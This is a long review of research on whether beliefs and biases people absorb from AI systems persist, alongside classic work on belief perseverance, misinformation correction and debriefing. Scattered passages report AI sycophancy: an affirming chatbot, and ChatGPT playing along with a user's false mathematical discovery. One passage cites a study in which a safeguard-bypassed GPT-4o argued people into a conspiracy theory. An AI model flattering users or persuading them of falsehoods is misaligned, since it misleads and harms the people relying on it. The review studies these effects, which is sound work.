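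The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people would follow the bad advice. Students with the AI misjudged 2.21 of the ten critical samples on average, compared with 0.69 for students working alone.

In the second experiment, 199 people judged 60 samples with or without the AI and then another 25 with no help. People who had used the AI got 35% of the critical samples wrong with it and 18% wrong once it was gone. The group that never had the AI got 6% wrong in the first set and 5% in the second.

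The third experiment gave each of 197 people 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, in one order or the other. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the critical samples wrong, and still got 33% wrong after the researchers switched it off. Vicente and Matute had expected working alone first to protect people from the AI's influence, but the people who started alone went from 7% wrong to 37% once they had the AI.

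In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), the same researchers repeated the experiment with 243 people. The table leaves out participants who were warned about AI errors before using the AI. The last column shows how much of the increase in errors remained after the AI was removed, treating that increase like an effect on belief.

| Experiment | Errors with the AI | Errors after removal | Errors by people without the AI | Share of extra errors left |
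|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% | 45% |
| 2023, third | 37% | 33% | 7%, before they received it | 87% |
| 2026, third | 35% | 24% | 4%, then 6% | 58% |

Vicente and Matute consider whether these people had learned something false from the AI or were just slow to start paying attention again. Inattention alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because people made hardly any errors on samples with 60% dark cells, which are just as mixed. The researchers also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the AI had never given advice. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 2.91 of these samples on average in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 in the other group. They seem to have learned a slightly wrong boundary between healthy and diseased tissue.

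Many of them also knew that the AI made mistakes. In the second experiment, 58% of the people who used it said they had noticed errors, as did about 81% of all participants in the third. The group still repeated the AI's errors after it was gone.

Vicente and Matute call this a long-term influence, which is too strong. The test without the AI followed in the same sitting, and the whole task took about 13 minutes in the 2026 replication. Nobody retested the participants the next day. Joseph Kvedar, a dermatologist at Harvard, told Scientific American, in *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, that the design was almost flawless as psychology but had very limited implications for physicians because the study involved no trained clinicians or approved diagnostic tools.

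The experiments also don't measure how the amount of exposure to the AI affects which beliefs last. The AI mislabeled ten samples in both the second and third experiments, and a larger share of errors remained in the third, where people had spent less time with it.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that an AI's influence grew with repeated exposure. Fifty people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Each time, they gave their own answer before seeing the answer of an AI that leaned toward "sad", so any drift in their answers came from earlier rounds. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI, 50.7% in the first of six blocks with it, and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift.

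That AI was present until the end, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have lasted. Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments included a test after exposure. A hundred participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterward, they chose a white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no increase. This test came right after the exposure, and Glickman and Sharot say researchers still need to find out how long such effects last.

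### Trials that lasted for weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of repeated conversation, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers adjusted the AI to be more or less warm and personal.

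People's attachment grew even as the novelty wore off. At first, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week, with most of the rise in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likable or helpful people found it. After four weeks, people's beliefs about whether AI systems are conscious had also shifted, but these are beliefs about AI, not about a subject on which people had come to rely on it.

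*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at whether agreement makes people more certain of their views. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, three groups discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a fourth group used no AI. People who talked to the affirming AI felt increasingly understood by it, although it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and was not significantly higher than among people who used the neutral AI. The affirming AI also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility.

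This counts against the idea that flattery steadily strengthens beliefs. But participants could choose from 16 topics, so many of them probably didn't spend three weeks on a single belief, unlike someone who returns to a private theory every day. Kirk and colleagues also found that feelings of connection and understanding declined over time, so people may not generally feel better understood by an AI as they use it more.

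A few trials followed people after their AI use changed or stopped, but they didn't measure whether beliefs formed with AI lasted. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers contacted people four weeks after the trial ended and asked whether they had kept up their daily task. In the chatbot group, 14 of 65 had, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people stopped using AI for a while. Two weeks after they were free to use it again, they were still less lonely than the comparison group, and their views of their own AI use had changed. The same design could show what happens to beliefs people picked up from an AI, if researchers recorded those beliefs before the break.

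Repeated exchanges may not always be necessary for a lasting effect. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), some patients received a chatbot link for a single medical visit, and the link expired right after it. Three to six months later, these patients were still getting more diagnostic tests than the others. The chatbot may have permanently changed what they asked their doctors for, or they may have kept consulting other AI tools at home.

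### Why heavy users can't settle the question

Without such trials, comparing heavy users with light ones can mislead, because people who already believe something have more reason to talk about it. Suppose a chatbot never changes anyone's mind. Of its 1,000 users, 100 arrive with an odd belief, and 80 of those talk to it for over an hour a day. Only 90 of the other 900 users talk that much. Then 80 of the 170 heavy users hold the belief (47%), compared with 20 of the 830 light users (2%). This gap could be mistaken for evidence that long conversations cause the belief, when it exists only because people with the belief talk to the chatbot more.

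Real users select themselves in a similar way. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or emotional support from an AI before the trial began. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the companion app Character.AI, those who interacted with it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it at follow-up (odds ratio 1.95).

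The chat logs of people with delusions have the same problem. Allan Brooks kept talking to ChatGPT partly because he believed in his discovery, and the conversations probably strengthened that belief. Comparing people who started out equally convinced would help, but loneliness or lack of sleep could still lengthen the conversations and also make the belief last. People who begin to doubt an idea may also stop talking about it, so the heaviest users would have the most persistent beliefs even if the extra hours had no effect.

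## Why do people keep a belief after the evidence for it is withdrawn?

People often keep a belief after its evidence turns out to be worthless because, by then, they have thought of their own reasons why it should be true. Psychologists reached this explanation in the 1970s and 1980s by giving people invented test scores and case histories, then admitting the deception. Unlike most of the AI experiments described so far, these studies tested what happens when someone discredits the source of a belief.

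### False scores on a test of empathy

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 female high school students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task that supposedly measured social sensitivity and empathy. The researchers then told each student her score, which they had assigned at random. According to *Belief Perseverance*, a page on the website Changing Minds, a third of the participants heard that they had judged 24 of 25 notes correctly, a third heard 17, and a third heard 10.

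Researchers then gave the students an outcome debriefing, telling them that their results were false and had nothing to do with their answers. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that the students understood and accepted this. Yet students who had been told they succeeded still rated their ability higher, and expected better future results, than students who had been told they failed.

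In the second experiment, with 144 female undergraduates, observers watched another woman do the task and overheard both the false result and the debriefing. They too kept their first impression of her ability. The observers had little reason to care about a stranger's score, so wounded pride or wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for their beliefs than for a person's beliefs about her own ability.

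Some participants instead received a process debriefing, which also explains how false beliefs survive such disclosures. This generally eliminated their false beliefs about themselves. They may have given up these beliefs, or they may have avoided answers that the researchers had just described as a mistake. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) note in their review that most early research on debriefing also found that a standard disclosure does not completely undo a deception.

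### Two invented firefighters

Anderson and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with a theory about the world, even one based on very little evidence. They gave 60 Stanford undergraduates case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to five dilemmas, each with a risky option and a cautious one. Half of the students read that the successful firefighter took the risks, and the other half read that he was the cautious one. Every student then wrote a page explaining the connection between risk-taking and success.

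Afterward, 40 of the 60 students read a detailed debriefing. It explained that the researchers had made up key information in the case studies, had decided at random which connection each student would see, and didn't know the true connection themselves. All 60 then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. Another ten students, the control group, made the same estimates without seeing any case studies.

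Among students who were not debriefed, those who had read about a successful risk-taker thought good firefighters would choose the risky option 41.8 percentage points more often than bad ones. Those who had read about a successful cautious man thought good firefighters would choose it 10.9 points less often. Among debriefed students, the figures were 31.7 points more often and 5.5 points less often. The control group's estimate was 19.4 points more often. The debriefing therefore reduced the gap between students who read about the risk-taker and those who read about the cautious man from 52.7 points to 37.2, leaving 71% of it.

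Anderson and colleagues write that the theories survived "virtually intact", because the reduction was not statistically significant. But each undebriefed group had only ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction of this size. The experiment is stronger evidence that the debriefing failed to remove the belief than that the debriefing had no effect.

The second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing an explanation affects how well a belief survives debriefing. This time the debriefing said that the case studies were fictitious. One third of the students explained the connection in writing before the debriefing, one third were debriefed without having written anything, and one third neither wrote an explanation nor were debriefed. The table shows the distance between the two opposing theories in each condition and, in brackets, that distance as a share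 of the distance among students who were not debriefed.

| What students estimated | No debriefing, no explanation | Debriefing after an explanation | Debriefing, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices on the whole test, good minus bad firefighters | 111.4 points | 74.3 points (67%) | 53.5 points (48%) |
| Risky choices in five new dilemmas, good minus bad firefighters | 80.6 points | 67.6 points (84%) | 36.0 points (45%) |
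| Which of four new trainees would succeed (scored from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 (73%) | 0.8 (15%) |

Students who wrote an explanation kept much more of the theory than those who wrote nothing. The latter still kept some of it, though their remaining difference on the four trainees was too small to distinguish from zero.

No group wrote an explanation and then skipped the debriefing, so it is unclear whether writing protected the belief from the debriefing or made it stronger beforehand, so that more was left after the same reduction. Either way, people who had explained the theory ended up further from where they would have been without the case studies.

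Anderson and colleagues also considered whether the students had misunderstood or disbelieved the debriefing. In interviews afterward, all of them could describe it accurately and none suspected another trick. They thought the connection they had studied was the right one, and that the fake cases had little to do with it. Several worried about the other half of the experiment, and one, who had read about a successful risk-taker, warned that it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

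Students may also have been trying to stay consistent with how they had rated the connection in the case studies before the debriefing. But Anderson and Ross still found perseverance in an earlier unpublished experiment that used the same materials without that rating.

### How an explanation outlasts its evidence

The students' explanations show how this could happen. Those who had seen a successful risk-taker often described a brave man saving people from a burning building while a timid one stood by. Those who had seen a successful cautious man described a careful man weighing the dangers while a reckless colleague rushed in and put lives at risk. Both stories sound reasonable, and neither includes the two men in the case studies.

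A person who sees a pattern looks for a cause and picks one that fits. That cause then becomes a reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. The debriefing discredits the two case studies but doesn't address whether brave firefighters save more people. It also gives the student no reason to think of an explanation for the opposite pattern, so the student still has only one explanation in mind. Anderson and colleagues compare this to a scientist who has worked out why early humans would have settled in a region and still thinks they probably did after the fossils that prompted the idea turn out to be worthless as evidence.

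The same reasoning can apply to test scores. A student told she got 24 notes right may remember how quickly she noticed a friend's unhappiness last year, while one told she got 10 right may remember a time when she noticed nothing. Both memories can be accurate, and they remain after the researchers admit they made up the scores.

Some evidence for this account comes from the students' explanations. In the first firefighter experiment, students who gave a general reason of this kind held on to the theory more firmly after the debriefing than students who just restated what the two case studies showed. In the second experiment, the relationship was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. It's also only a correlation, and students who already found the theory convincing may have found it easier to think of a general reason.

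Explaining an event can also make people think it is more likely, even if it has never happened. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which participants explained a possible event in someone's life and then rated it as more likely.

If explaining a belief preserves it, preventing people from explaining it should let it fade. Fleming and Arrowood tested this in *Information Processing and the Perseverance of Discredited Self-Perceptions* (1979) by giving participants false results and keeping some of them busy with another task before the debriefing. The distracted participants' beliefs did not persist after the debriefing. The explanation account predicts this, but a distracting task might also weaken a belief by stopping people from paying attention to their result at all.

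A second test adds the competing explanation that the debriefing leaves out. Anderson and colleagues suggested this in 1980, and Anderson tried it in 1982 in *Inoculation and Counterexplanation*. Participants who explained the opposite connection after the debriefing kept less of their original theory. So did participants who thought about reasons for both connections before seeing any case studies.

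Lord, Lepper and Preston found something similar in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), when people with strong views on the death penalty evaluated research about it. Asking them to be fair and unbiased had little effect, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion made their evaluations less one-sided. No one had discredited this research, so the experiment is about biased reasoning in general rather than belief perseverance.

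Counter-explanation might help someone with a false belief without improving their reasoning. If explaining a connection makes it seem more likely regardless of the evidence, explaining the opposite connection may just push people the other way. Their answers could then end up close to the control group's because the two biases cancel out.

### Knowing in advance that the information is false

Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff offered a rival account in *The Transparency of Denial* (1985). They repeated the suicide-note task with scores of 24 and 10, but told some participants, before giving them a score, that it would be false. The score still influenced these participants.

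This is hard to reconcile with the explanation account, since people have no obvious reason to explain a number they already know is meaningless. Wegner and colleagues proposed that a denial doesn't stop people from thinking about what it denies. A man who reads that his neighbor was not involved in a fraud must think about the neighbor and the fraud together to understand the sentence, and may feel less comfortable with the neighbor afterward.

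The two accounts differ most clearly on how much it should help to warn people in advance that the information is false. A warning should help a great deal if people keep beliefs because they explained them before learning the truth, but much less if the information influences them just by being in their minds. The 1985 result favors the second prediction for beliefs about people's own scores. It doesn't rule out explanation completely, because someone told "you got 24 right, but we made that up" might still wonder whether she would be good at the task and think of reasons why.

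The rival account also can't easily explain why writing an explanation made such a difference in the second firefighter experiment, since all the debriefed students had the same information in mind. Mere exposure to the information probably leaves a modest influence, and writing an explanation adds to it.

### The warehouse fire

People can remember that information was retracted and still use it in later reasoning, which is called the continued influence effect. Its best-known demonstration is a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek repeated the experiment with French speakers in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (2023).

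The 44 participants read 15 short messages about a warehouse fire. For 21 of them, the sixth message said that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders, and the thirteenth said that the closet had actually been empty. The other 23 learned from the start that it was empty. For each of six questions about the fire, such as where the explosions probably happened, participants then divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which involved the paint and gas.

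People who had read the false report gave those answers 21.7 of the 60 available points. People who hadn't read it gave them 15.8, barely more than the 15 they would get from an even split. The two groups remembered the story equally well, each answering about 5 of 8 memory questions correctly.

The difference is 0.69 standard deviations, less than half of the 1.52 in the original experiment, and the confidence interval is wide, from 0.08 to 1.29. The experiment also can't show how much the correction helped, because everyone who read the false report also read the correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that in experiments with an uncorrected group, a correction usually reduces people's reliance on the false information, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it.

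One reason may be that the false report and the correction compete in memory. When asked about the explosions, a person easily recalls the gas cylinders but must also recall that the closet was empty. Another reason may be that the correction leaves the fire without a good explanation. Johnson and Seifert found that a correction works better when it supplies a different cause, such as arson. This is similar to counter-explanation, because people can drop the old story more easily when another one accounts for the same facts.

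Another experiment, by Connor Desai and Reimers in 2019, suggests that a denial alone can give people an idea. The control group never read the false report, but read that a closet "reportedly containing" the paint and gas had been empty. Laurent and colleagues describe how this group mentioned the flammable materials as often as people who had read the false report first. Connor Desai and Reimers interpret this as a sign that the denial put the materials in people's minds, as Wegner and colleagues would expect. Alternatively, the correction may have worked perfectly, and both groups mentioned paint and gas because they are an obvious cause of an explosion.

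Across many experiments, the continued influence effect is small. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. It found an average correlation of −0.05 between people receiving false information that was later corrected and reasoning as if they had never seen it. This effect is about a tenth of a standard deviation and was only just statistically significant (p = .045).

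Walter and Tukachinsky also report that corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction was delayed. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the same source as the false information.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such averages. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, uses research on correcting scientific misinformation to argue that they mean little, since meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their meta-analysis of studies on belief perseverance, debunking and continued influence against critics who thought it underestimated how well corrections work. Some of the disagreement may come from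 mixing two comparisons, since a correction can work well compared with no correction and still leave people more influenced by a falsehood than if they had never heard it.

### Beliefs that return later

A correction can also work at first and then wear off. In the sleeper effect, a message becomes more influential over time because people forget their reason for distrusting it or stop connecting that reason with the message. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies this idea to warnings on fake news. A reader who sees a "disputed" label may dismiss the article that day but remember only the story weeks later.

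Suppose an article raises belief in a claim from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale among people who see no label, and only to 51 among people who do. A month later, both groups might be at 55. The article has lost half its effect on the first group, while belief in the second has risen 4 points without anyone reading the article again. Researchers who measured belief only on the first day would conclude that the label prevented almost all of the article's effect.

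The effect doesn't always appear. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis, found that people who had a reason to distrust a message became more persuaded by it over time when both the message and the reason had made a strong impression at first. The increase was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for distrust came after it.

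The timing of a warning probably matters because people who are warned first can discount the arguments as they read them. If the warning comes last, they have already worked the arguments into their picture of events and must remember the warning separately. *The continued influence effect and situation models* builds on this idea. Participants learned about a source's credibility either early or late, and were tested 45 minutes later. The researchers expected the immediate effect of a late disclosure to have disappeared by then.

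### Have the early experiments held up?

No large, preregistered replication of the 1975 or 1980 experiments appears to exist. The firefighter results depend on groups of 10 or 20 students at one university, and early findings from small samples often shrink or disappear. Laurent and colleagues mention a project in which only 35 of 97 attempts to replicate psychology studies succeeded. Their own replication of the warehouse fire experiment found the effect again, but at less than half its original size. The percentages in the firefighter table could well be too high too, because the samples were small.

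The finding that people keep beliefs after the evidence is withdrawn is more secure than the estimates of how strong the effect is. Wegner and colleagues replicated it with the suicide-note task ten years after the original study, and McFarland, Cheam and Buehler replicated it again with false test results in 2007. It is less certain that beliefs persist because people have come up with explanations for them, since much of the evidence for this comes from a few small experiments by closely connected researchers.

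### What long AI conversations have in common with these experiments

Long conversations with a chatbot share several features with these experiments. But nobody appears to have run an experiment that discredits a belief people built up with an AI over weeks, so applying these findings to chatbots is an inference.

Long AI conversations can also produce explanations for a belief, sometimes at much greater length. Anderson's students wrote one page, while J., the legal professional who developed a philosophy with ChatGPT, accumulated thousands. Someone in his position may have many reasons for a belief that don't depend on trusting the chatbot, and learning that it flatters everyone would not remove those reasons. However, the chatbot wrote many of those pages, and the firefighter experiments tested only explanations that people wrote themselves. An explanation written by a chatbot might be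 easier to give up, or it might last longer because it is more detailed and better written.

People's accounts of their conversations also suggest that discrediting an AI might have limited effect. When Costello and colleagues asked participants about an AI that had tried to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, those it persuaded overwhelmingly credited its facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer credited its trustworthiness or expertise. People who remember a claim as a fact, rather than as something a chatbot told them, may not reconsider it when they lose confidence in the chatbot. But people don't always know what persuaded them, and unpersuaded participants did complain that the AI was untrustworthy.

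Allan Brooks stopped believing in his mathematical discovery within a day, although his case had all three features that weaken corrections in Walter and Tukachinsky's analysis: a trusted source, constant repetition and a long delay. But the correction came partly from ChatGPT itself, and Gemini's suggestion that ChatGPT was playing along gave him another explanation for the praise, both of which help corrections work. The newspaper article about Brooks may have helped James in a similar way. It gave him another explanation for why a chatbot would seem sentient, much as news of an arsonist gives readers another explanation for the warehouse fire.

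Kumkale and Albarracín's conditions suggest that a sleeper effect is most likely in someone who has thought hard about impressive arguments for weeks and only then learns why they should distrust them. The idea might seem more plausible again months after such a break, even without further contact with the chatbot.

The old experiments could also make AI-induced beliefs seem harder to correct than they are. Anderson's students learned that their evidence was fake, but nobody gave them evidence that their theory was wrong. Refuting a belief can weaken it more than discrediting the evidence for it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed argued for a conspiracy theory, and participants then received a corrective debriefing. Belief fell 19.2 points from its level just after the conversation, ending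 lower than it had been at the start. However, those participants had held the new belief only briefly and had not spent weeks finding reasons for it.

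## How well does debriefing undo false beliefs in deception experiments?

Debriefing usually removes most of a planted false belief if researchers tell participants exactly which claim was false. Telling them only that some of the information was wrong does much less. Even after a good debriefing, people can keep a vivid image of an event they no longer believe happened. Debriefing has also worked less well when the experiment made people think badly of themselves.

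### What a debriefing has to achieve

Researchers debrief people mainly for ethical reasons. Someone who takes part in a study of vaccine rumors shouldn't skip a vaccination because of a story the researchers made up. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should take reasonable steps to correct participants' misconceptions. Debriefing also teaches people about research and lets researchers check whether anyone saw through the deception.

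Debriefing usually aims to return people to the state they were in before the study. To show that it worked, researchers would have to compare debriefed participants, days or weeks later, with people who never encountered the false information. They would also need a group that saw the false information and got no debriefing, because beliefs fade on their own. Few studies include this group, since it means deliberately leaving people misinformed.

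Researchers rarely report testing whether debriefing works. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, reviewed 346 papers from 2016 to 2021 that exposed people to real-world misinformation. Only 27% of the papers mentioned a debriefing, and only one reported testing whether it had worked. Some debriefings probably went unreported, because when the reviewers surveyed authors, the replies covered 97 of the papers and said participants had been debriefed in about 73% of them.

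### Naming the false detail

In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus tested debriefing in two experiments. In the first, 373 students watched a 45-second video of a theft in a park. Most then answered questions that falsely implied that a woman's gray jacket was red and that the thief stole a camera instead of a wallet. A research assistant then read out a typical debriefing, disclosing that the study contained misinformation but not what it was. Five days later, 75% of the misled students who had first said the jacket was red said so again, and 63% of those who had chosen the camera chose it again.

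The second experiment, with 439 students, added a group that got no debriefing and a group that got an enhanced debriefing. The enhanced debriefing explained how memory errors arise, described their role in mistaken eyewitness identifications, and reassured students that such errors are normal. It also named one of the two false details, the camera. The table shows how many of the misled students who initially gave the false answer repeated it about eight days later.

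| Debriefing | Still said the jacket was red | Still said the thief took a camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% |
| Typical | 78% | 65% |
| Enhanced, naming only the camera | 74% | 18% |

The typical debriefing was little better than none. Students who know that something was false, but not what, can't correct their answer, so this isn't necessarily belief perseverance. Explaining how false memories form didn't help them correct their answer about the jacket either. Process debriefing worked much better in the 1975 suicide-note experiment, but those students knew that the false information was their own score.

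Greenspan and Loftus did not test whether naming the camera would have worked without the rest of the enhanced debriefing, and they mention earlier studies in which naming a false detail didn't always help. The students also had no reason to care what the thief took, so they lost nothing by giving up their false belief about the camera.

Blank and Launay (2014) meta-analyzed eyewitness experiments in which researchers warned people after exposing them to misinformation. On average, these warnings cut the misinformation effect to less than half its usual size. The typical debriefing in the second experiment was less effective, perhaps because it was vague or because the students had a week to forget it.

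### Fake news a week and six months later

*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) followed up readers of an Irish news site who had each read two of four fake stories about COVID-19 in May 2020. One of the four said that a drug company was ignoring complications from its vaccine. In the debriefing, the researchers showed each person both stories again, said they had made them up, and gave accurate information on each topic.

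A week later, 1,547 people rated all four stories. The average truth rating was 18.9 out of 100 for stories they had seen before and 22.1 for new ones, compared with 28.9 in the original study. Greene and Murphy also found no sleeper effect in people's plans. People who had read the vaccine story and its correction were as likely to intend to get vaccinated as people who had not yet seen it.

The results for memory were different. About 7% of people who had already read the vaccine story said they remembered the events from somewhere other than the study, compared with 2% of people reading it for the first time. Some of them probably remembered the story but forgot where they had read it.

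One story was also much harder to correct than the others. It said that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for misusing Facebook data. At the end of the follow-up, just after participants were told again in a debriefing that the story was false, 22% said they believed it, compared with 5% to 7% for each of the other three stories. The app story may have fitted people's existing worries about privacy.

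Greene and Murphy did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, so they had no undebriefed group. The final analysis included only about a third of the original 4,228 participants, and people who disliked being deceived may have been less likely to return.

*Fool Me Twice* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) is the longest of these fake-news follow-ups. A week before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, the researchers had shown people an invented story about a campaign that had to destroy illegal posters. The debriefing repeated the story with the word "FALSE" above it. Six months later, 630 of these people took another survey, as did 474 newcomers who had never seen the researchers' fake news. The share of returning participants who claimed to remember the poster story had fallen from 24% to 14%, while 21% of the newcomers claimed to remember it.

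General suspicion could explain this result as well as a correction that lasted six months. Returning participants were also less likely than newcomers to claim to remember a fake story that was new to everyone (9% against 16%), and this 7-point gap was the same as the gap for the story that the researchers had corrected. When Murphy and colleagues warned everyone that some of the stories might be fake, 66% of returning participants picked out the poster story, hardly more than the 62% of newcomers. Only 5% of the returning participants who explained how they spotted the fakes mentioned the earlier survey.

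Most returning participants had probably forgotten the specific correction and were just warier of stories from these researchers. That wariness would not return them to how they were before, and it might lead them to doubt true stories too. Only 15% of them remembered a true story about Pope Francis, compared with 25% of newcomers, although the two groups did equally well on another true story. Still, the study found no sign that the original deception had made people easier to fool.

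Other experiments suggest that debriefings do less when a falsehood is political. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) showed Americans misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. It raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with a group that saw unrelated content. Among people who read a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher, or 59% of the full effect. The experiment was too small to show whether the debriefing had helped. Standard debriefings worked better for harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

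Clayton and colleagues then tried a stronger debriefing in two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people. Participants read a detailed fact-check and had to click a button beside a statement affirming that they knew they had seen false information. Their beliefs became over two points more accurate on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no detectable effect. But people reported their beliefs moments after formally declaring the claim false, and some may have wanted to be consistent. Clayton and colleagues leave to future research whether the change was sincere and whether it lasts.

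### When the belief goes and the memory stays

A nonbelieved memory is a memory of an event that the person no longer thinks happened. The psychologist Jean Piaget had an early childhood memory of his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him. Years later he learned that she had invented the attack, but he could still picture it.

Debriefing can produce non-believed memories, in which people still seem to remember an event they no longer believe happened. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) had participants imitate simple actions, then showed them doctored videos in which they seemed to have performed other actions too. Debriefing weakened participants' belief that they had performed the fake actions, but something like a memory of performing them remained.

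In a 2013 experiment by Otgaar and colleagues, people came to remember a childhood balloon ride that never happened. After the debriefing, more than half of them gave up the memory, and another 38% still remembered the ride but didn't believe it had happened. Only one person still remembered the ride and believed in it. Greenspan and Loftus quote a participant who accepted their father's word that there had been no ride but added, "I really still have images of the balloon."

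*Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) measured belief and memory separately in 123 adults. A relative of each participant, usually the mother, supplied details of a typical family shopping trip. The researchers used these details to write a false story in which the participant got lost in a shopping center at age five, then interviewed the participant about it twice. By the end of the interviews, 17 people said they remembered the event and another 64 believed it had happened. The interviewer then explained, slowly and from a script, that the researchers had invented the story. The table shows how many people gave each answer afterward.

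| Answer | Right after the debriefing | Three days later |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered it and believed it | 4 | 2 |
| Remembered it but didn't believe it | 9 | 4 |
| Believed it but didn't remember it | 4 | 6 |
| Neither | 101 | 89 |

Within minutes of debriefing, the share of participants who believed the false event had happened fell from about two thirds to 7%. This study had no undebriefed group either, but beliefs would hardly have faded that fast on their own. Memories faded more slowly, and the clearest ones tended to last, though only six people still reported one after three days. The two people who still believed they had been lost as children may really have been lost on some other occasion. In the follow-up, 17% of people said they had definitely or probably gone along with the interviewer, so some of the original "memories" may never have been sincere.

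Remembering a false event without believing it happened is probably less harmful than believing it did. In experiments that convince people a food once made them sick, those who believe it are more likely to avoid the food than those who only remember it. But the memory could become convincing again if the person forgot the debriefing, and three days is too short to show whether this happens.

In an experiment by Oeberst and colleagues (2021), highly suggestive interviews gave 56% of participants in one group a false childhood memory. Before revealing which events were false, the researchers explained that people can mistake photographs or family stories for memories, and the share fell to 23%. They later debriefed everyone fully, but at a one-year follow-up about a quarter of participants still remembered the false event or accepted that it had happened. The event may really have happened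 to some of them, because the researchers had chosen common mishaps such as getting lost.

That can't explain the results of a 2009 study by Otgaar and colleagues, who convinced elementary school children that they had once choked on candy or been abducted by a UFO. According to Greenspan and Loftus, nearly 40% still strongly endorsed the memory after the debriefing. Children may find it harder than adults to accept that a grown-up made up a story and insisted it was true. But the procedures also differed from those used with adults, so age may not be the reason.

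### Believing someone who has just admitted lying

A debriefer has just admitted to deceiving the participants, and Holmes warned in 1976 that they might take the debriefing for another trick. In the shopping center study, interviewers offered this as a possible reason to the eight people who still believed the story, and none of them chose it. Four thought their relative had forgotten the event. Others found the story too plausible to give up, and one called it "the type of thing that would have happened".

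Some participants may have been too polite to call the interviewer a liar. Politeness could also make debriefing look more effective than it is, because people may agree with a debriefer they don't quite believe. So a researcher who had not interviewed the participants sent them the follow-up survey, and false beliefs were just as rare in their answers.

Debriefers also have unusual authority because they invented the story. The researchers could say exactly where the shopping center story came from and which details they got from the mother. A therapist or police officer who doubts someone's memory can seldom do that. A third person can also be credible, like the father in the balloon study.

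### False information about oneself

Debriefing has a worse record after experiments that threaten people's self-esteem. *Debriefed but still troubled?* (Miketta and Friese, 2019) tested whether debriefing undoes the harm. According to a 2022 review by Greene and colleagues, changes in people's views of themselves lasted for two weeks, and debriefing only partly corrected them. In her dissertation, Miketta writes that researchers are confident debriefing restores participants' well-being, despite a lack of evidence.

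One reason may be that these experiments change feelings as well as beliefs. A participant who learns that her bad test score was fake has still spent time feeling stupid, and may now feel foolish for having believed it.

The debriefer also has less to tell a participant who was given a false test score. Researchers usually don't know how able she really is, so they can only discredit the score, and any real failures she has recalled in the meantime are still evidence of low ability. When researchers have invented a shopping trip, they can refute the belief by saying that the trip never happened. This difference may matter more than whether the belief is about oneself, since a false memory of getting lost at the age of five is also about oneself. But the studies differ in many other ways, and none of them tested this explanation directly.

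More thorough debriefings seem to help. Greenspan and Loftus report that false feedback has less lasting influence when researchers explain how they produced it, as McFarland, Cheam and Buehler did in 2007, or give a longer debriefing tailored to the person, as Miketta and Friese did.

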